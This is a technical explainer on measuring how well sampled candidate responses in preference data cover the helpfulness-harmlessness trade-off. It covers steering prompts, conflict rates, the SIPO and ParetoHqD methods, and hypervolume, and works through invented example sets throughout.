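# Measuring how well sampled responses cover a trade-off between objectives

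## Candidate responses, objectives and the trade-off front

Preference data record which of several responses to a prompt was judged best by a person or an AI model. Developers use these data to train large language models that have already learned to predict text. Most of the qualities they train for are usually compatible, but some conflict. For example, a chatbot that answers every medical question in full is more helpful than one that sends the user to a doctor, but also more dangerous. In such cases, it matters which responses the judge could choose from. Coverage is how well those responses provide good answers along the whole trade-off. Steerability is how reliably the trained model's behaviour moves along the trade-off when someone requests a different balance. Developers can measure coverage before they pay for this training, so it would be useful to know whether it predicts steerability.

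### How preference data are made

Song's (2026) survey, *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, divides alignment tuning into three stages. In response synthesis, a language model generates a candidate set of several responses to a prompt, usually two to sixteen. In preference evaluation, human annotators or a judging model score or compare the responses. In preference instantiation, developers turn these judgements into a training signal, which may be a number for each response, a pair of preferred and rejected responses, or a ranking of the whole set.

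An optimisation method then adjusts the model, now called the policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses reinforcement learning to train the policy to score highly on a separate reward model, which is trained to predict the judgements. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward model and raises the probability of the preferred response in each pair relative to the rejected one. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of responses to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

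Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected about 64,000 instructions for the well-known *UltraFeedback* dataset and drew four responses to each from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

Song points out that alignment methods operate only on sampled responses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the consequence with a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some users would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model hardly ever produces the religious reply, the dataset will contain no comparison between the two, so the first group's preference will not appear in it, however carefully the annotators work.

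### Why ordinary samples resemble each other

A language model generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. Temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of 1, the sampler uses the model's own probabilities, and lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens. Candidate responses are usually sampled independently at a temperature of 1 or somewhat below, and they are often very similar.

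In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses per model to each of 100 open-ended questions at temperature 1.0. They compared the responses by their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the content of a text, on a scale where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, the average similarity within a model's 50 responses exceeded 0.8. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) obtained nearly the same figure, 0.805, from 15 newer models, but they doubt what it means. Two responses to one prompt that express plainly different ideas already have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, because they share a topic and a format. Some of the effect remains after accounting for this, since 61.2% of the pairs that Jiang and colleagues drew with a sampler meant to increase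 variety exceed 0.8, compared with only 20% to 32% of the different-idea pairs. A count that uses no embeddings also supports the effect, as 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time compared it to a river.

Much of the narrowing happens in post-training, the phase that includes preference training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, a family of open models with a released checkpoint for each stage. They drew 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks at temperature 0.6 and estimated how many of the 16 were effectively distinct in meaning. The base model gave about 3.4 and the fully post-trained models about 1.8. Vocabulary stayed as varied or became more so, so the later models' responses expressed the same thing in different words. Where in training the loss occurred depended on the data. Fine-tuning on the reasoning of two teacher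 models removed 62% of the base model's semantic diversity, compared with 38% for a line of models fine-tuned on a broader mixture. However, a judging model preferred the post-trained models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons.

Part of the explanation is the objective that PPO and DPO share in their usual form, which is to maximise reward while staying close to the base model. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) gives the ideal solution, in which each response's probability under the base model is multiplied by exp(βr) and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. Here r is the response's reward, and β is larger when training lets the model move further from the base model. If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.05, the higher-reward response becomes 1.6 times as likely as the other at β = 10 and 148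 times as likely at β = 100. An answer that only a slight majority of annotators prefer can therefore become the one the model gives almost every time.

Annotators also introduce bias. According to research reviewed in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), they tend to favour text to which a base model already assigns a high probability, even when choosing between equally correct responses. A reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would therefore still favour the conventional answer. But fine-tuning does not always narrow a model's output, according to the same paper. Depending on the model and the dataset, the output can also be more varied than the text it should match.

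Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 and found no consistent relation between temperature and the range of values that the responses expressed. Raising the temperature may therefore not widen that range, since more randomness in word choice doesn't necessarily produce a different position.

### Steering prompts

Another remedy is to ask for different responses. While sampling, developers can add a steering prompt, which is a temporary instruction meant to push a response towards one side of a trade-off. For a medical question, they might sample one response with an instruction to answer as completely as possible and another with an instruction to put safety first. They then delete the instructions and store both responses as answers to the plain question. Judging and training go ahead as usual, although removing the instructions affects what the model can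 learn.

The idea has several variants. Cui and colleagues picked a "principle" at random for each response, such as one about honesty, and added it to the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes the user's message. Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *RLCD*, used opposed pairs of prompts, because two responses to the same prompt are often so close in quality that a judging model's verdict is mostly noise. They generated one response under a prompt for, say, a harmless reply and the other under a prompt for a harmful one, and labelled the first as preferred without using a judge. They advise wording the two prompts almost identically, so that the responses differ as little as possible except in the intended quality. The same advice applies to prompts meant to span a trade-off, but each of those prompts also has to ask for something a reasonable user might want, and a deliberately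 harmful reply may simply be a bad one.

Zhang and colleagues needed only one steering prompt, which instructed the model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" at once. They later trained models on such sets. They argue that models have learned the less common values well enough, but that their default responses don't reflect them.

The separation between sampling and training is clearest in *VSPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which steers the model with a vector rather than through the prompt. The vector is a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to a behaviour such as verbosity. *VSPO* samples responses to each prompt with the vector at several strengths, for example from −0.3 to 0.3, and then applies the training update to the model without the vector.

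Steering depends on the model's ability to follow the instruction, which one-sided training can weaken. Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned three models towards one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism, and then instructed them to answer from the other side. The models started out highly steerable both ways and became steadily harder to steer away from the trained side. Most failures coincided with an inability to recognise which answer matched the requested view, and outright refusal was rarer. The models could still argue the other side in their own words for some time after they had stopped choosing it in multiple-choice questions, so free-text candidate sets may be less affected. Even so, a team that samples from a model after long one-sided training should check that its steering prompts still have an effect.

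### Reward vectors, dominance and preference weights

Checking whether a candidate set spans a trade-off requires scoring each response on each quality separately. Each quality is called an objective, and a response's reward vector is the list of its scores, one per objective. The vectors in *UltraFeedback* have four entries. The examples here use only two, (helpfulness, harmlessness), which are enough to explain the measures. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

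Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, object that combining the scores into one number at the start makes engineers guess, before anyone has seen the alternatives, at a balance that other people should choose. Combining the scores also discards the information that matters for coverage. For example, a reckless response at (0.95, 0.20) and a timid one at (0.20, 0.95) have the same average, 0.575.

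Some pairs of responses can be ranked without deciding how much weight each objective deserves. One response dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. For example, a response at (0.88, 0.85) dominates one at (0.80, 0.55). Neither of the responses at (0.95, 0.20) and (0.80, 0.55) dominates the other, because the first is more helpful and the second is more harmless. Two responses with identical scores do not dominate each other either. The Pareto front of a collection of responses is the set of reward vectors that no other vector in the collection dominates.

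Choosing between points on a front does require a view about the balance, and a preference weight expresses it. This is a number w from 0 to 1 that gives the importance of the first objective, with 1 − w left for the second. A response's weighted score is then

w × helpfulness + (1 − w) × harmlessness.

At w = 0.8, the reckless response scores 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.80 and the timid one scores 0.35. At w = 0.2, the scores swap. A dominated response never scores higher than the response that dominates it, whatever the weight. With more than two objectives, the weight becomes a vector of non-negative numbers that sum to 1, as in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026). *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a unit vector whose entries may be negative, so (0.8, −0.6) on helpfulness and verbosity favours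 responses that are helpful and short.

### Three different fronts

"The Pareto front" can refer to three things in this field, and a claim that holds for one often doesn't hold for the others.

The front of a candidate set can be computed from the scores of the few responses sampled for one prompt. It has at most as many points as the set has responses.

The front of all attainable responses depends on everything the model could say to a given prompt, which nobody can list, and it differs from prompt to prompt. Wang and colleagues give the example of a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* that must be both very helpful and very short. Such a summary may not exist, in which case no sampling method will find it. A narrow candidate set may therefore reflect poor sampling or a prompt that leaves little to trade off, and the set's scores alone are not enough to tell which.

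Lee and colleagues build a trained policy's front from averages. For each preference weight that a user might request, they plot one point, which gives the policy's expected score on each objective over many prompts and responses. These averages can hide how individual responses balance the objectives. A policy that answers half its prompts at (0.95, 0.20) and the other half at (0.20, 0.95) averages (0.575, 0.575), although none of its responses has that balance. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter, who may want to balance cost and comfort over the year or on every single trip, and these two aims call for different methods.

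### Four candidate sets

Suppose a user writes, "I've run out of my sleeping tablets and my doctor is away until Monday. What can I take instead?" Here are four invented candidate sets for that prompt, with scores written as (helpfulness, harmlessness).

| Set | Origin | Reward vectors |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ordinary sampling | (0.82, 0.52), (0.80, 0.55), (0.79, 0.56), (0.78, 0.57) |
| B | Steering prompts | (0.95, 0.20), (0.80, 0.55), (0.55, 0.80), (0.20, 0.95) |
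| C | Four paraphrases of one excellent answer | (0.88, 0.85) four times |
| D | A ladder of quality | (0.2, 0.2), (0.4, 0.4), (0.6, 0.6), (0.8, 0.8) |

Every response in set A recommends a common over-the-counter remedy and adds a line of caution. The responses are so similar that an annotator who cares most about helpfulness and one who cares most about safety will choose based on phrasing or chance. Their choices will reveal almost nothing about how their priorities differ.

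Set B gives annotators a real choice. Its first response lists several substitutes with doses and does not ask what else the user takes. The second is an ordinary answer like those in set A. The third suggests sleep habits and a call to a pharmacist, without naming a medicine, and the last declines to discuss medicines at all. An annotator's choice among them gives some information about the balance he or she wants.

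The answer in set C tells the user how to ask a pharmacist for an emergency supply, warns that stopping some sleeping tablets suddenly can cause withdrawal, and names one short-term option and who should avoid it. Here too, the annotator can choose only between wordings. But any of the four responses would serve almost anyone well, and only someone who cared almost exclusively about one objective would prefer a response from the ends of set B. Set C also shows how the front of a candidate set can mislead. All four responses in B are on B's own front, but the answer in C dominates the middle two, so those two cannot be on the front of all the responses the model could have given.

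The responses in Set D range from one that recommends a few glasses of wine to one that is sound and careful. Each response dominates the ones below it, so the best is easy to pick, and annotators with quite different priorities will agree on it. Their choices can teach a model to give better answers, but not what to give up when helpfulness and harmlessness conflict.

A good measure of coverage should distinguish all four sets. A and C are both narrow, but the single answer in C is far better on harmlessness and somewhat better on helpfulness. Scores vary widely within both B and D, but the differences concern the balance between the objectives only in B.

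## Score spread and conflict between objectives

### Range, standard deviation and distance

The simplest check on a candidate set is how much its scores vary. The range of an objective is the highest score in the set minus the lowest. Helpfulness has a range of 0.04 in set A, 0.75 in B, 0 in C and 0.60 in D. The standard deviation uses every score and is roughly the typical distance of a score from the set's average. It ranks the sets in the same order, at 0.015 in A, 0.284 in B, 0 in C and 0.224 in D.

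Both measures are calculated for one objective at a time. To compare whole reward vectors, a developer can add up the absolute differences between two responses across all objectives (the L1 distance), then average this distance over all pairs in the set. For example, the first two responses in B differ by 0.15 in helpfulness and 0.35 in harmlessness, so their distance is 0.50. The average over B's six pairs is 0.833, compared with 0.048 for A, 0 for C and 0.667 for D.

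A low average means the set offers little choice of any kind, as is true of A and C. A high average is harder to interpret. D's average distance is four-fifths of B's, although D's responses differ only in quality.

The average distance can also be higher for a set with no responses in the middle. Replacing B's two middle responses with copies of the two at the ends would raise the average distance from 0.833 to 1.0 and leave the range at 0.75. It would also remove both of the responses that suit a user who wants a balanced answer.

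### Level and trade-off position

Splitting each reward vector into two new numbers separates B from D. With h for helpfulness and s for harmlessness, they are

level = (h + s)/2 and trade-off position = (h − s)/2.

Level measures overall quality with the two objectives weighted equally. Position is positive when a response scores higher on helpfulness than on harmlessness, and negative when it scores lower. The split loses no information, because the helpfulness score h is level plus position and the harmlessness score s is level minus position.

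The responses in B have levels of 0.575, 0.675, 0.675 and 0.575, and positions of 0.375, 0.125, −0.125 and −0.375. In D, the levels rise from 0.2 to 0.8 and every position is 0. The range of position is 0.75 in B, 0.045 in A, and 0 in C and D.

The split also explains why the L1 distance didn't distinguish B from D. The L1 distance between two responses is twice their difference in level or twice their difference in position, whichever is larger. The larger difference is always in position for B and in level for D, but the distance alone doesn't show which it is.

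The variance (squared standard deviation) of level plus the variance of position equals the average variance of the two objectives. Position accounts for 97% of this total in B and none of it in D. But it also accounts for 98% in A, where there is hardly any variance, so the percentage is useful only alongside the range.

Position is meaningful only if the two scales are comparable. If a judge gives helpfulness scores between 0.6 and 0.7 but uses the whole scale for harmlessness, position will mostly reflect harmlessness, so developers should first put the scores on a common scale. With more than two objectives, they can subtract a response's average score from each of its scores, which gives a position with one entry per objective.

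### Correlation and conflict rate

Two other common measures describe how the objectives are related. The correlation between objectives runs from −1, when one score falls in a straight line as the other rises, to +1, when they rise together in a straight line. The conflict rate is the share of response pairs in which each response scores higher than the other on one of the two objectives.

| Measure | A | B | C | D |
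|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise L1 distance | 0.048 | 0.833 | 0 | 0.667 |
| Range of level | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Range of trade-off position | 0.045 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation | −0.99 | −0.94 | undefined | +1 |
| Conflict rate | 100% | 100% | undefined | 0% |

Both measures separate B from D, but neither separates B from A. Among the four near-identical answers in A, each small gain in harmlessness happens to come with a small loss of helpfulness, so every pair conflicts and the correlation is even stronger than in B. A pair conflicts whenever its difference in position is larger than its difference in level, however small both are. With two objectives and no ties, this is equivalent to neither response dominating the other.

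One remedy is to count a conflict only when both differences exceed a threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, the conflict rate falls to 0% in A and stays at 100% in B. The threshold should be larger than the scorer's typical error, since noisy scores can create conflicts even among identical responses. *MAPES* (2026), a method that trains a separate expert model for each value, also uses the size of the differences. For each pair in *UltraFeedback*, it subtracts the rejected response's score from the chosen one's on each of the four qualities. It then assigns the pair to the quality with the largest positive gap and discards pairs with no positive gap. About 22,000 of 36,000 pairs remain after the four groups are balanced.

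Unlike distance and position, the conflict rate doesn't change when one objective's scale is stretched or compressed, because it depends only on which response scores higher. But it does change with how developers treat ties and which direction they count as better. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) drop ties and find that helpfulness and verbosity conflict on 22.6% of pairs in HelpSteer, a dataset of responses that people rated on five qualities. When they count shorter answers as better, the figure becomes 77.4%. They also test whether the conflict rate predicts training results, with mixed success.

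For coverage, the correlation between objectives should be computed across responses to the same prompt. An easy question may get answers that are both helpful and harmless, and a hard one may get answers that are neither. Pooling answers to both questions would produce a positive correlation even if every gain in helpfulness reduced harmlessness within each prompt.

A low conflict rate can reflect objectives that leave little to steer, rather than a fault in the sampling. Lee and colleagues took pairs of responses from a model not yet optimised for either objective and measured how often two reward models ranked each pair the same way. Where the objectives barely conflicted, the front stayed short after training. In the most extreme case, their method gave nearly identical responses at every preference weight, and even training a separate policy for each weight spread the results only slightly.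 However, ordinary samples can also miss a conflict that steering prompts would bring out, so the measurement is worth repeating on steered responses.

### Checking whether steering prompts worked

A wide range of position doesn't prove that the steering prompts caused it. Suppose a developer samples four responses to one question with an instruction to be as complete as possible, and four with an instruction to put safety first. The first group has positions of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and the second has −0.10, −0.20, −0.30 and −0.40. The share of variance in position that the steering prompt explains is

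Σ nₖ(mₖ − m)² / Σ (pᵢ − m)².

Here pᵢ is the position of response i, m is the average of all the positions, nₖ is the number of responses under steering prompt k, and mₖ is their average position. The group averages are 0.25 and −0.25, and the overall average is 0. The numerator is 8 × 0.25² = 0.50 and the denominator is 0.60, so the prompts explain 83% of the variance.

Suppose instead that, of the same eight positions, the first instruction had produced 0.40, 0.10, −0.20 and −0.30, and the second had produced the rest. Both groups would average 0, so the share would be 0%. The set would have the same spread, but the instructions would have had no consistent effect on it. The set might still be useful for training, but the developer would have no reason to expect the same instructions to produce the same spread on the next question.

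Small samples inflate this share. If the steering prompts did nothing, chance alone would give an average share of (k − 1)/(n − 1) for k steering prompts and n responses. That is 14% for two prompts and eight responses, and 43% for four prompts and eight responses. With one response per steering prompt, the share is always 100%, whether or not the prompts have any effect. Developers can avoid this inflation by subtracting each user question's average position, so that differences between questions don't affect the share, and then pooling responses across many questions.

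The group averages should also lie in the intended order, because prompts that push responses the wrong way still explain variance. The range should be wide, since prompts can explain nearly all the variance even when the spread is negligible. The steering prompts should explain only a small share of the variance in level. If they explain a large share, one of the instructions may be producing worse answers, as a deliberately harmful prompt would.

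### Do conflicting pairs harm training?

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* that conflict between objectives hampers training, although it has so far seemed desirable in a candidate set. In BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions, they found that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict on 53.83% of pairs. In HelpSteer, the conflict rate is 11.86% with three objectives, 15.89% with four and 17.94% with five. The rate rises because they count a pair as conflicting if any two objectives disagree, so conflict rates are comparable only between datasets with the same number of objectives.

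They then built training sets of equal size in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted, and used them to test two DPO-based methods. *DPO soups* trains one model per objective and averages the models' parameters according to the preference weight. *MODPO* trains a model for each weight and adjusts the DPO loss to account for the second objective. With both methods, more conflict lowered the trained front. At 90%, the *DPO soups* front came close to the scores of the model before preference training. One likely reason is that its two models had learned from nearly opposite labels, so averaging them cancelled much of what each had learned.

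But removing conflict also had a drawback. Li and colleagues report that lower conflict ratios generally narrowed the range of scores the models covered as the preference weight changed.

A pair of responses on which two objectives conflict can still teach the model something about the requested balance, even with the simplest method Li and colleagues discuss, a weighted sum of one DPO loss per objective. Suppose that helpfulness favours response a and harmlessness favours response b. Let m be the model's learned margin in favour of a, and let σ(m) be the logistic function, which turns the margin into a probability of preferring a. The two losses are −log σ(m) and −log σ(−m), which are not exact opposites, although Li and colleagues describe them that way. With weight w on helpfulness and 1 − w on harmlessness, the slope of the weighted sum is σ(m) − w, so the loss is lowest when σ(m) = w.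 The pair therefore trains the model to prefer a with probability 0.8 when w = 0.8, and with probability 0.2 when w = 0.2.

If both objectives favour a, the two losses are identical and the weights have no effect. On a dataset with no conflicts, the training objective would therefore be the same at every preference weight, and the resulting models could differ only by chance. The loss also ignores the size of score differences, so a pair from A, where the scores differ by 0.01, counts as much as a pair from B. If many near-identical responses conflict, much of the training can go towards fitting accidental differences in wording.

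*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested DPO trained only on the pairs where the objectives agree. On an artificial problem with a known Pareto front, this approach missed large parts of the front. It was also among the weakest in the paper's experiments with language models. On Llama-3.1-8B, it reached normalised scores of 0.31 for helpfulness and 0.30 for harmlessness, compared with 0.48 and 0.46 for the paper's own method. In the four example sets, this filter would delete every pair in A and B and keep all of D.

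Other results suggest that the choice of conflicting pairs matters more than their number. In *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025), plain DPO on a whole dataset became much worse as conflict increased, but training on a subset chosen with the separate scores continued to perform well. In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) decide separately for each pair and objective whether to collect a label. Their method favours labels that are likely to contradict the policy's current preference and would move the policy in a direction not covered by earlier labels for that objective. A conflicting pair can therefore be worth labelling for harmlessness but not for helpfulness.

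Vu and colleagues gave every method 1,800 labels. On a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 7.66 on its weaker objective with their method, 5.30 with the best competing method and 3.79 with random selection. Differences were much smaller on datasets with four or five objectives. All these methods could select conflicting pairs, so the scores mainly reflect the value of choosing pairs well. A separate analysis provides more direct evidence on conflict, since excluding all conflicting pairs could worsen the results.

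### SIPO: adding a response that is better on both objectives

Li and colleagues keep the questions with conflicting pairs but change what the model learns from them. Their method, *SIPO*, looks for a new response c that beats both original responses, a and b, on every objective. It then trains the model to prefer c to a and c to b, so the objectives agree on both comparisons. Li and colleagues call c "Pareto-optimal", although it only has to beat a and b and may be far from the Pareto front of all attainable responses.

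*SIPO* first trains one model per objective with DPO, then combines their next-token predictions at several preference weights to sample a range of responses. The models next review each response for flaws and rewrite it. A filter keeps a rewritten response only if it scores higher than both original responses according to every single-objective model and several mixtures of them. If more than one passes, the filter keeps the one with the highest average score. This process produced 2,102 new responses from 2,500 conflicting examples in BeaverTails and 369 from 582 in HelpSteer. *SIPO* then fine-tunes the single-objective models on the new pairs.

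The trained front improved on both datasets. On BeaverTails, the average gains were 2.1 points for helpfulness and 3.0 for harmlessness, on the scales of the reward models used for evaluation. Removing the filter hurt results more than removing the rewriting step. Li and colleagues saw no gain when they applied the same procedure to pairs that did not conflict, which supports their view that it works by resolving conflicts.

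The new responses were not always better on both objectives. The filter relies on the trained models' own estimates, which only partly matched the scores from the separate reward models. On HelpSteer, the new responses scored 6% higher on correctness and 27% higher on verbosity than the better of the two originals. On BeaverTails, they were far more harmless but averaged about 0.4 points lower on helpfulness than the responses preferred for helpfulness.

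The example sets suggest a reason. To beat both middle responses in B, (0.80, 0.55) and (0.55, 0.80), a new response must score above 0.80 on each objective, as the response in C does at (0.88, 0.85). To beat both end responses, it must score above 0.95 on each, and such a response may not exist. *SIPO* can therefore resolve a conflict between two mediocre responses, but it may have no solution for the widest trade-offs.

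### ParetoHqD: training on responses near the front

In *ParetoHqD*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also select for quality, but they choose separate data for each preference weight. They object to selecting responses by weighted score because very different responses can tie, as the reckless and timid ones in B do at w = 0.5. Training on both would give a model no consistent signal about how to balance the objectives.

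They represent a preference as a direction instead. It is a ray that starts at the ideal point, which combines the highest score found in the data on each objective. If the scores in the data run from 0 to 1, the ray starts at (1, 1) and passes through (w, 1 − w). A response lies on it when

(1 − h)/(1 − s) = (1 − w)/w.

An objective's shortfall from the ideal should shrink as its weight grows. The four responses in B lie on the rays for w = 0.94, 0.69, 0.31 and 0.06. Those in A all lie on rays for w between 0.66 and 0.73, and those in D all lie on the ray for w = 0.5.

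Direction alone is not enough to select good responses, since the worst response in D is on the same ray as the best. *ParetoHqD* therefore finds the Pareto front of the dataset, removes those responses, finds the front of the remainder, and repeats until it has enough data. For each of 11 preference weights, it then takes the 100 responses nearest the ray and fine-tunes a copy of Llama-2 7B to imitate them. To reduce overfitting to so few examples, it uses three of the resulting models to generate responses to 10,000 more prompts. It then selects the 50 best-matching responses for each weight from the fronts of this new data and fine-tunes again.

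Gu and colleagues compared the trained fronts by hypervolume, the area of score space that a front dominates. On helpfulness and harmlessness, *ParetoHqD* scored highest at 0.7526, followed by *Rewards-in-Context*, which writes the desired scores into the prompt, at 0.6325. *MODPO* scored 0.5074. Training *ParetoHqD* took 55.87 GPU hours, compared with 132.47 for *Rewards-in-Context*. Of the responses from *ParetoHqD*, 7.03% were extremely short or repeated a phrase more than three times, compared with 13.99% to 49.71% for the other methods. The comparison with *MODPO* is somewhat uneven, because Gu and colleagues trained *MODPO* for only five preference weights, and adding points to a front cannot reduce its hypervolume.

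A further test separated the effect of using little data from the effect of using rays. After the first stage, training on the 100 responses with the highest weighted scores gave almost as few broken responses (6.74%) as training on the 100 nearest the ray (6.11%). But selecting by weighted score produced a narrower range of trade-offs. So the small, high-quality dataset seems to explain most of the improvement in fluency, while the rays contribute to the spread.

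*ParetoHqD* searches for fronts across the whole dataset, so it compares responses to different prompts. A very helpful answer to one question and a very harmless answer to another can both be on the same front. The dataset may therefore look well spread even if each prompt's candidate set is as narrow as A. The paper's results support choosing good responses in several directions, but they don't show that each prompt needs all of those directions.

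### When quality and spread agree

Spread does not measure quality. If every score in B were 0.2 lower, its distances, range of position, correlation and conflict rate would stay the same, but the answer in C would then dominate all four responses in B. *SIPO* and *ParetoHqD* both give reasons to reject such a set.

Their advice is compatible with wanting spread when the responses differ in position and each is about as good as the model can manage at that position. The two conflict when a developer keeps a poor response only because it is extreme, or discards a good extreme response because it disagrees with others.

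Adding C's answer to B gives the set an excellent balanced response and removes nothing. But the new answer dominates the two middle responses, so the conflict rate falls from 100% to 80%, and the mean pairwise distance from 0.833 to 0.726. The range of position remains 0.75. A developer who selected sets for high conflict or distance would therefore reject this improvement.

*SIPO* samples at several preference weights but then keeps only the response with the highest average score for each question, which works against spread. A developer who wants both quality and spread could instead keep the best response near each of several rays and use *SIPO*'s comparisons to replace only those that another response dominates.

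## Hypervolume and distance to a reference front

Hypervolume combines the quality and the spread of a set in a single number. With two objectives, it is an area. The developer first chooses a reference point, which is a deliberately poor pair of scores such as (0, 0). Each response then defines a rectangle with one corner at the reference point and the opposite corner at its reward vector. This rectangle contains every pair of scores above the reference point that the response matches or beats. The hypervolume of the set is the total area of the rectangles, counting any overlap once. With three objectives, the rectangles become boxes and the area becomes a volume. For a set S and a reference point r, the general definition is

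HV(S, r) = volume of the union of the boxes from r to a, over all responses a in S.

### The sweep algorithm

With two objectives, a short procedure gives the exact area:

1. Discard any response that does not beat the reference point on both objectives.
2. Sort the rest from most to least helpful.
3. Start with a total of 0 and a height equal to the reference point's harmlessness.
4. Go through the responses in order. If a response's harmlessness is above the current height, multiply the difference by the response's helpfulness (measured from the reference point), add the result to the total, and raise the height to that response's harmlessness. Otherwise skip the response, because an earlier one already covers its rectangle.

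For set B and the reference point (0, 0), the steps are as follows.

| Response | Width | Height added | Area added |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.95, 0.20) | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.1900 |
| (0.80, 0.55) | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.2800 |
| (0.55, 0.80) | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.1375 |
| (0.20, 0.95) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.0300 |

The total is 0.638. The same procedure gives 0.466 for A, 0.748 for C and 0.640 for D. In C, the first copy of the answer adds 0.88 × 0.85 and the other three add nothing. In D, the best response adds 0.8 × 0.8, and the other responses add nothing because the area it covers includes theirs.

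### Why C and D score higher than B

B offers the widest choice of the four sets but comes third. A single response that scores 0.80 on both objectives beats it, because one large rectangle can cover more area than four overlapping ones.

C's high value is reasonable, since its answer would serve almost anyone well. D's value is harder to defend as a measure of coverage, because deleting its three worse responses would leave the hypervolume at 0.640 but give an annotator nothing to choose between. A high hypervolume can therefore mean that a set covers the trade-off, contains one very good balanced response, or some of both.

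The same thing happens with trained models. *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) steers a language model while it writes, without changing its parameters. At each step, three small add-on models score seven possible continuations for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the preference weights determine how much each score counts. Over seven settings of the weights, this method had a hypervolume of 0.580, the highest of the six methods compared. But its average safety score stayed between 0.955 and 0.973, and its quality score between 0.787 and 0.821. The scores of *Rewarded Soups*, which averages the parameters of single-objective models, varied much more. With all the weight on harmlessness, its safety score reached 0.998 and its quality score fell to 0.408. Its hypervolume was only 0.506. The method with the highest hypervolume therefore hardly changed its behaviour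 when the requested balance changed.

### Pareto compliance

Hypervolume owes much of its popularity to Pareto compliance. One set of responses is better than another if, for every response in the other set, it contains one at least as good on every objective, and the reverse is not true. A measure is strictly Pareto compliant if it always gives the better set the better value. Karl, Pielok and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, note that hypervolume is strictly compliant and requires no prior knowledge of the true front. According to Tanabe and Ishibuchi (2020), in *An Analysis of Quality Indicators Using Approximated Optimal Distributions*, hypervolume was the only strictly compliant measure then known.

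Simpler measures can fail this test. Adding C's answer to B produces a better set and raises hypervolume from 0.638 to 0.782, but it lowers both the conflict rate and the mean pairwise distance. Averages can also fail it. Li, Chen and Yao (2020), in *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?*, construct two sets in which every member of the second is dominated by some member of the first, yet the second has the better average on both objectives. A few poor members worsen the first set's average, although nobody would have to choose them.

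Compliance settles a comparison only when one set is better than the other. This is true of only two of the six pairs of example sets, since C is better than both A and D. C is not better than B, because it has no response that matches B's most helpful one on helpfulness or B's most harmless one on harmlessness. In the other four comparisons, the order depends on the shape of the front and on the reference point.

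### The reference point

Moving the reference point from (0, 0) down to (−t, −t) adds

t × (best helpfulness + best harmlessness) + t²

to a set's hypervolume. The two best scores may belong to different responses. They add up to 1.90 in B, 1.73 in C, 1.60 in D and 1.39 in A, so B gains most as the reference point moves away.

| Reference point | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0.228 | 0.298 | 0.442 | 0.360 |
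| (0.125, 0.125) | 0.308 | 0.416 | 0.547 | 0.456 |
| (0, 0) | 0.466 | 0.638 | 0.748 | 0.640 |
| (−0.05, −0.05) | 0.538 | 0.735 | 0.837 | 0.723 |
| (−1, −1) | 2.856 | 3.538 | 3.478 | 3.240 |

B overtakes D when t exceeds 0.008 and overtakes C when t exceeds 0.65. None of these reference points is wrong, although few people would choose (−1, −1) for scores that cannot fall below 0.

The point (0.2, 0.2) combines the worst score on each objective across the four sets. It also combines the worst scores on their joint Pareto front, which optimisation researchers call the nadir point. Karl and colleagues report that people often use the nadir point, or a point slightly beyond it, as the reference point. If the nadir point itself is used here, B's two end responses add no area because each has a score of 0.2. Deleting them would make the set worse but leave its hypervolume at 0.298, so the measure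 is no longer strictly compliant.

The usual remedy is to set the reference point some margin below the worst scores. Li, Chen and Yao say a common margin is a tenth of the front's range, which puts the reference point at (0.125, 0.125) here. They also describe a rule that depends on the number of points. For two objectives and n responses, the margin is the range divided by n − 1, which puts the reference point at (−0.05, −0.05) for sets of four. D scores higher than B under the first rule but lower under the second. Li, Chen and Yao found no consensus on the right choice, but they suggest a distant reference point when people care most about extreme solutions.

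Whatever the rule, the developer should use the same reference point for every set in a comparison. If each set's own worst scores defined its reference point, C would have a hypervolume of 0.

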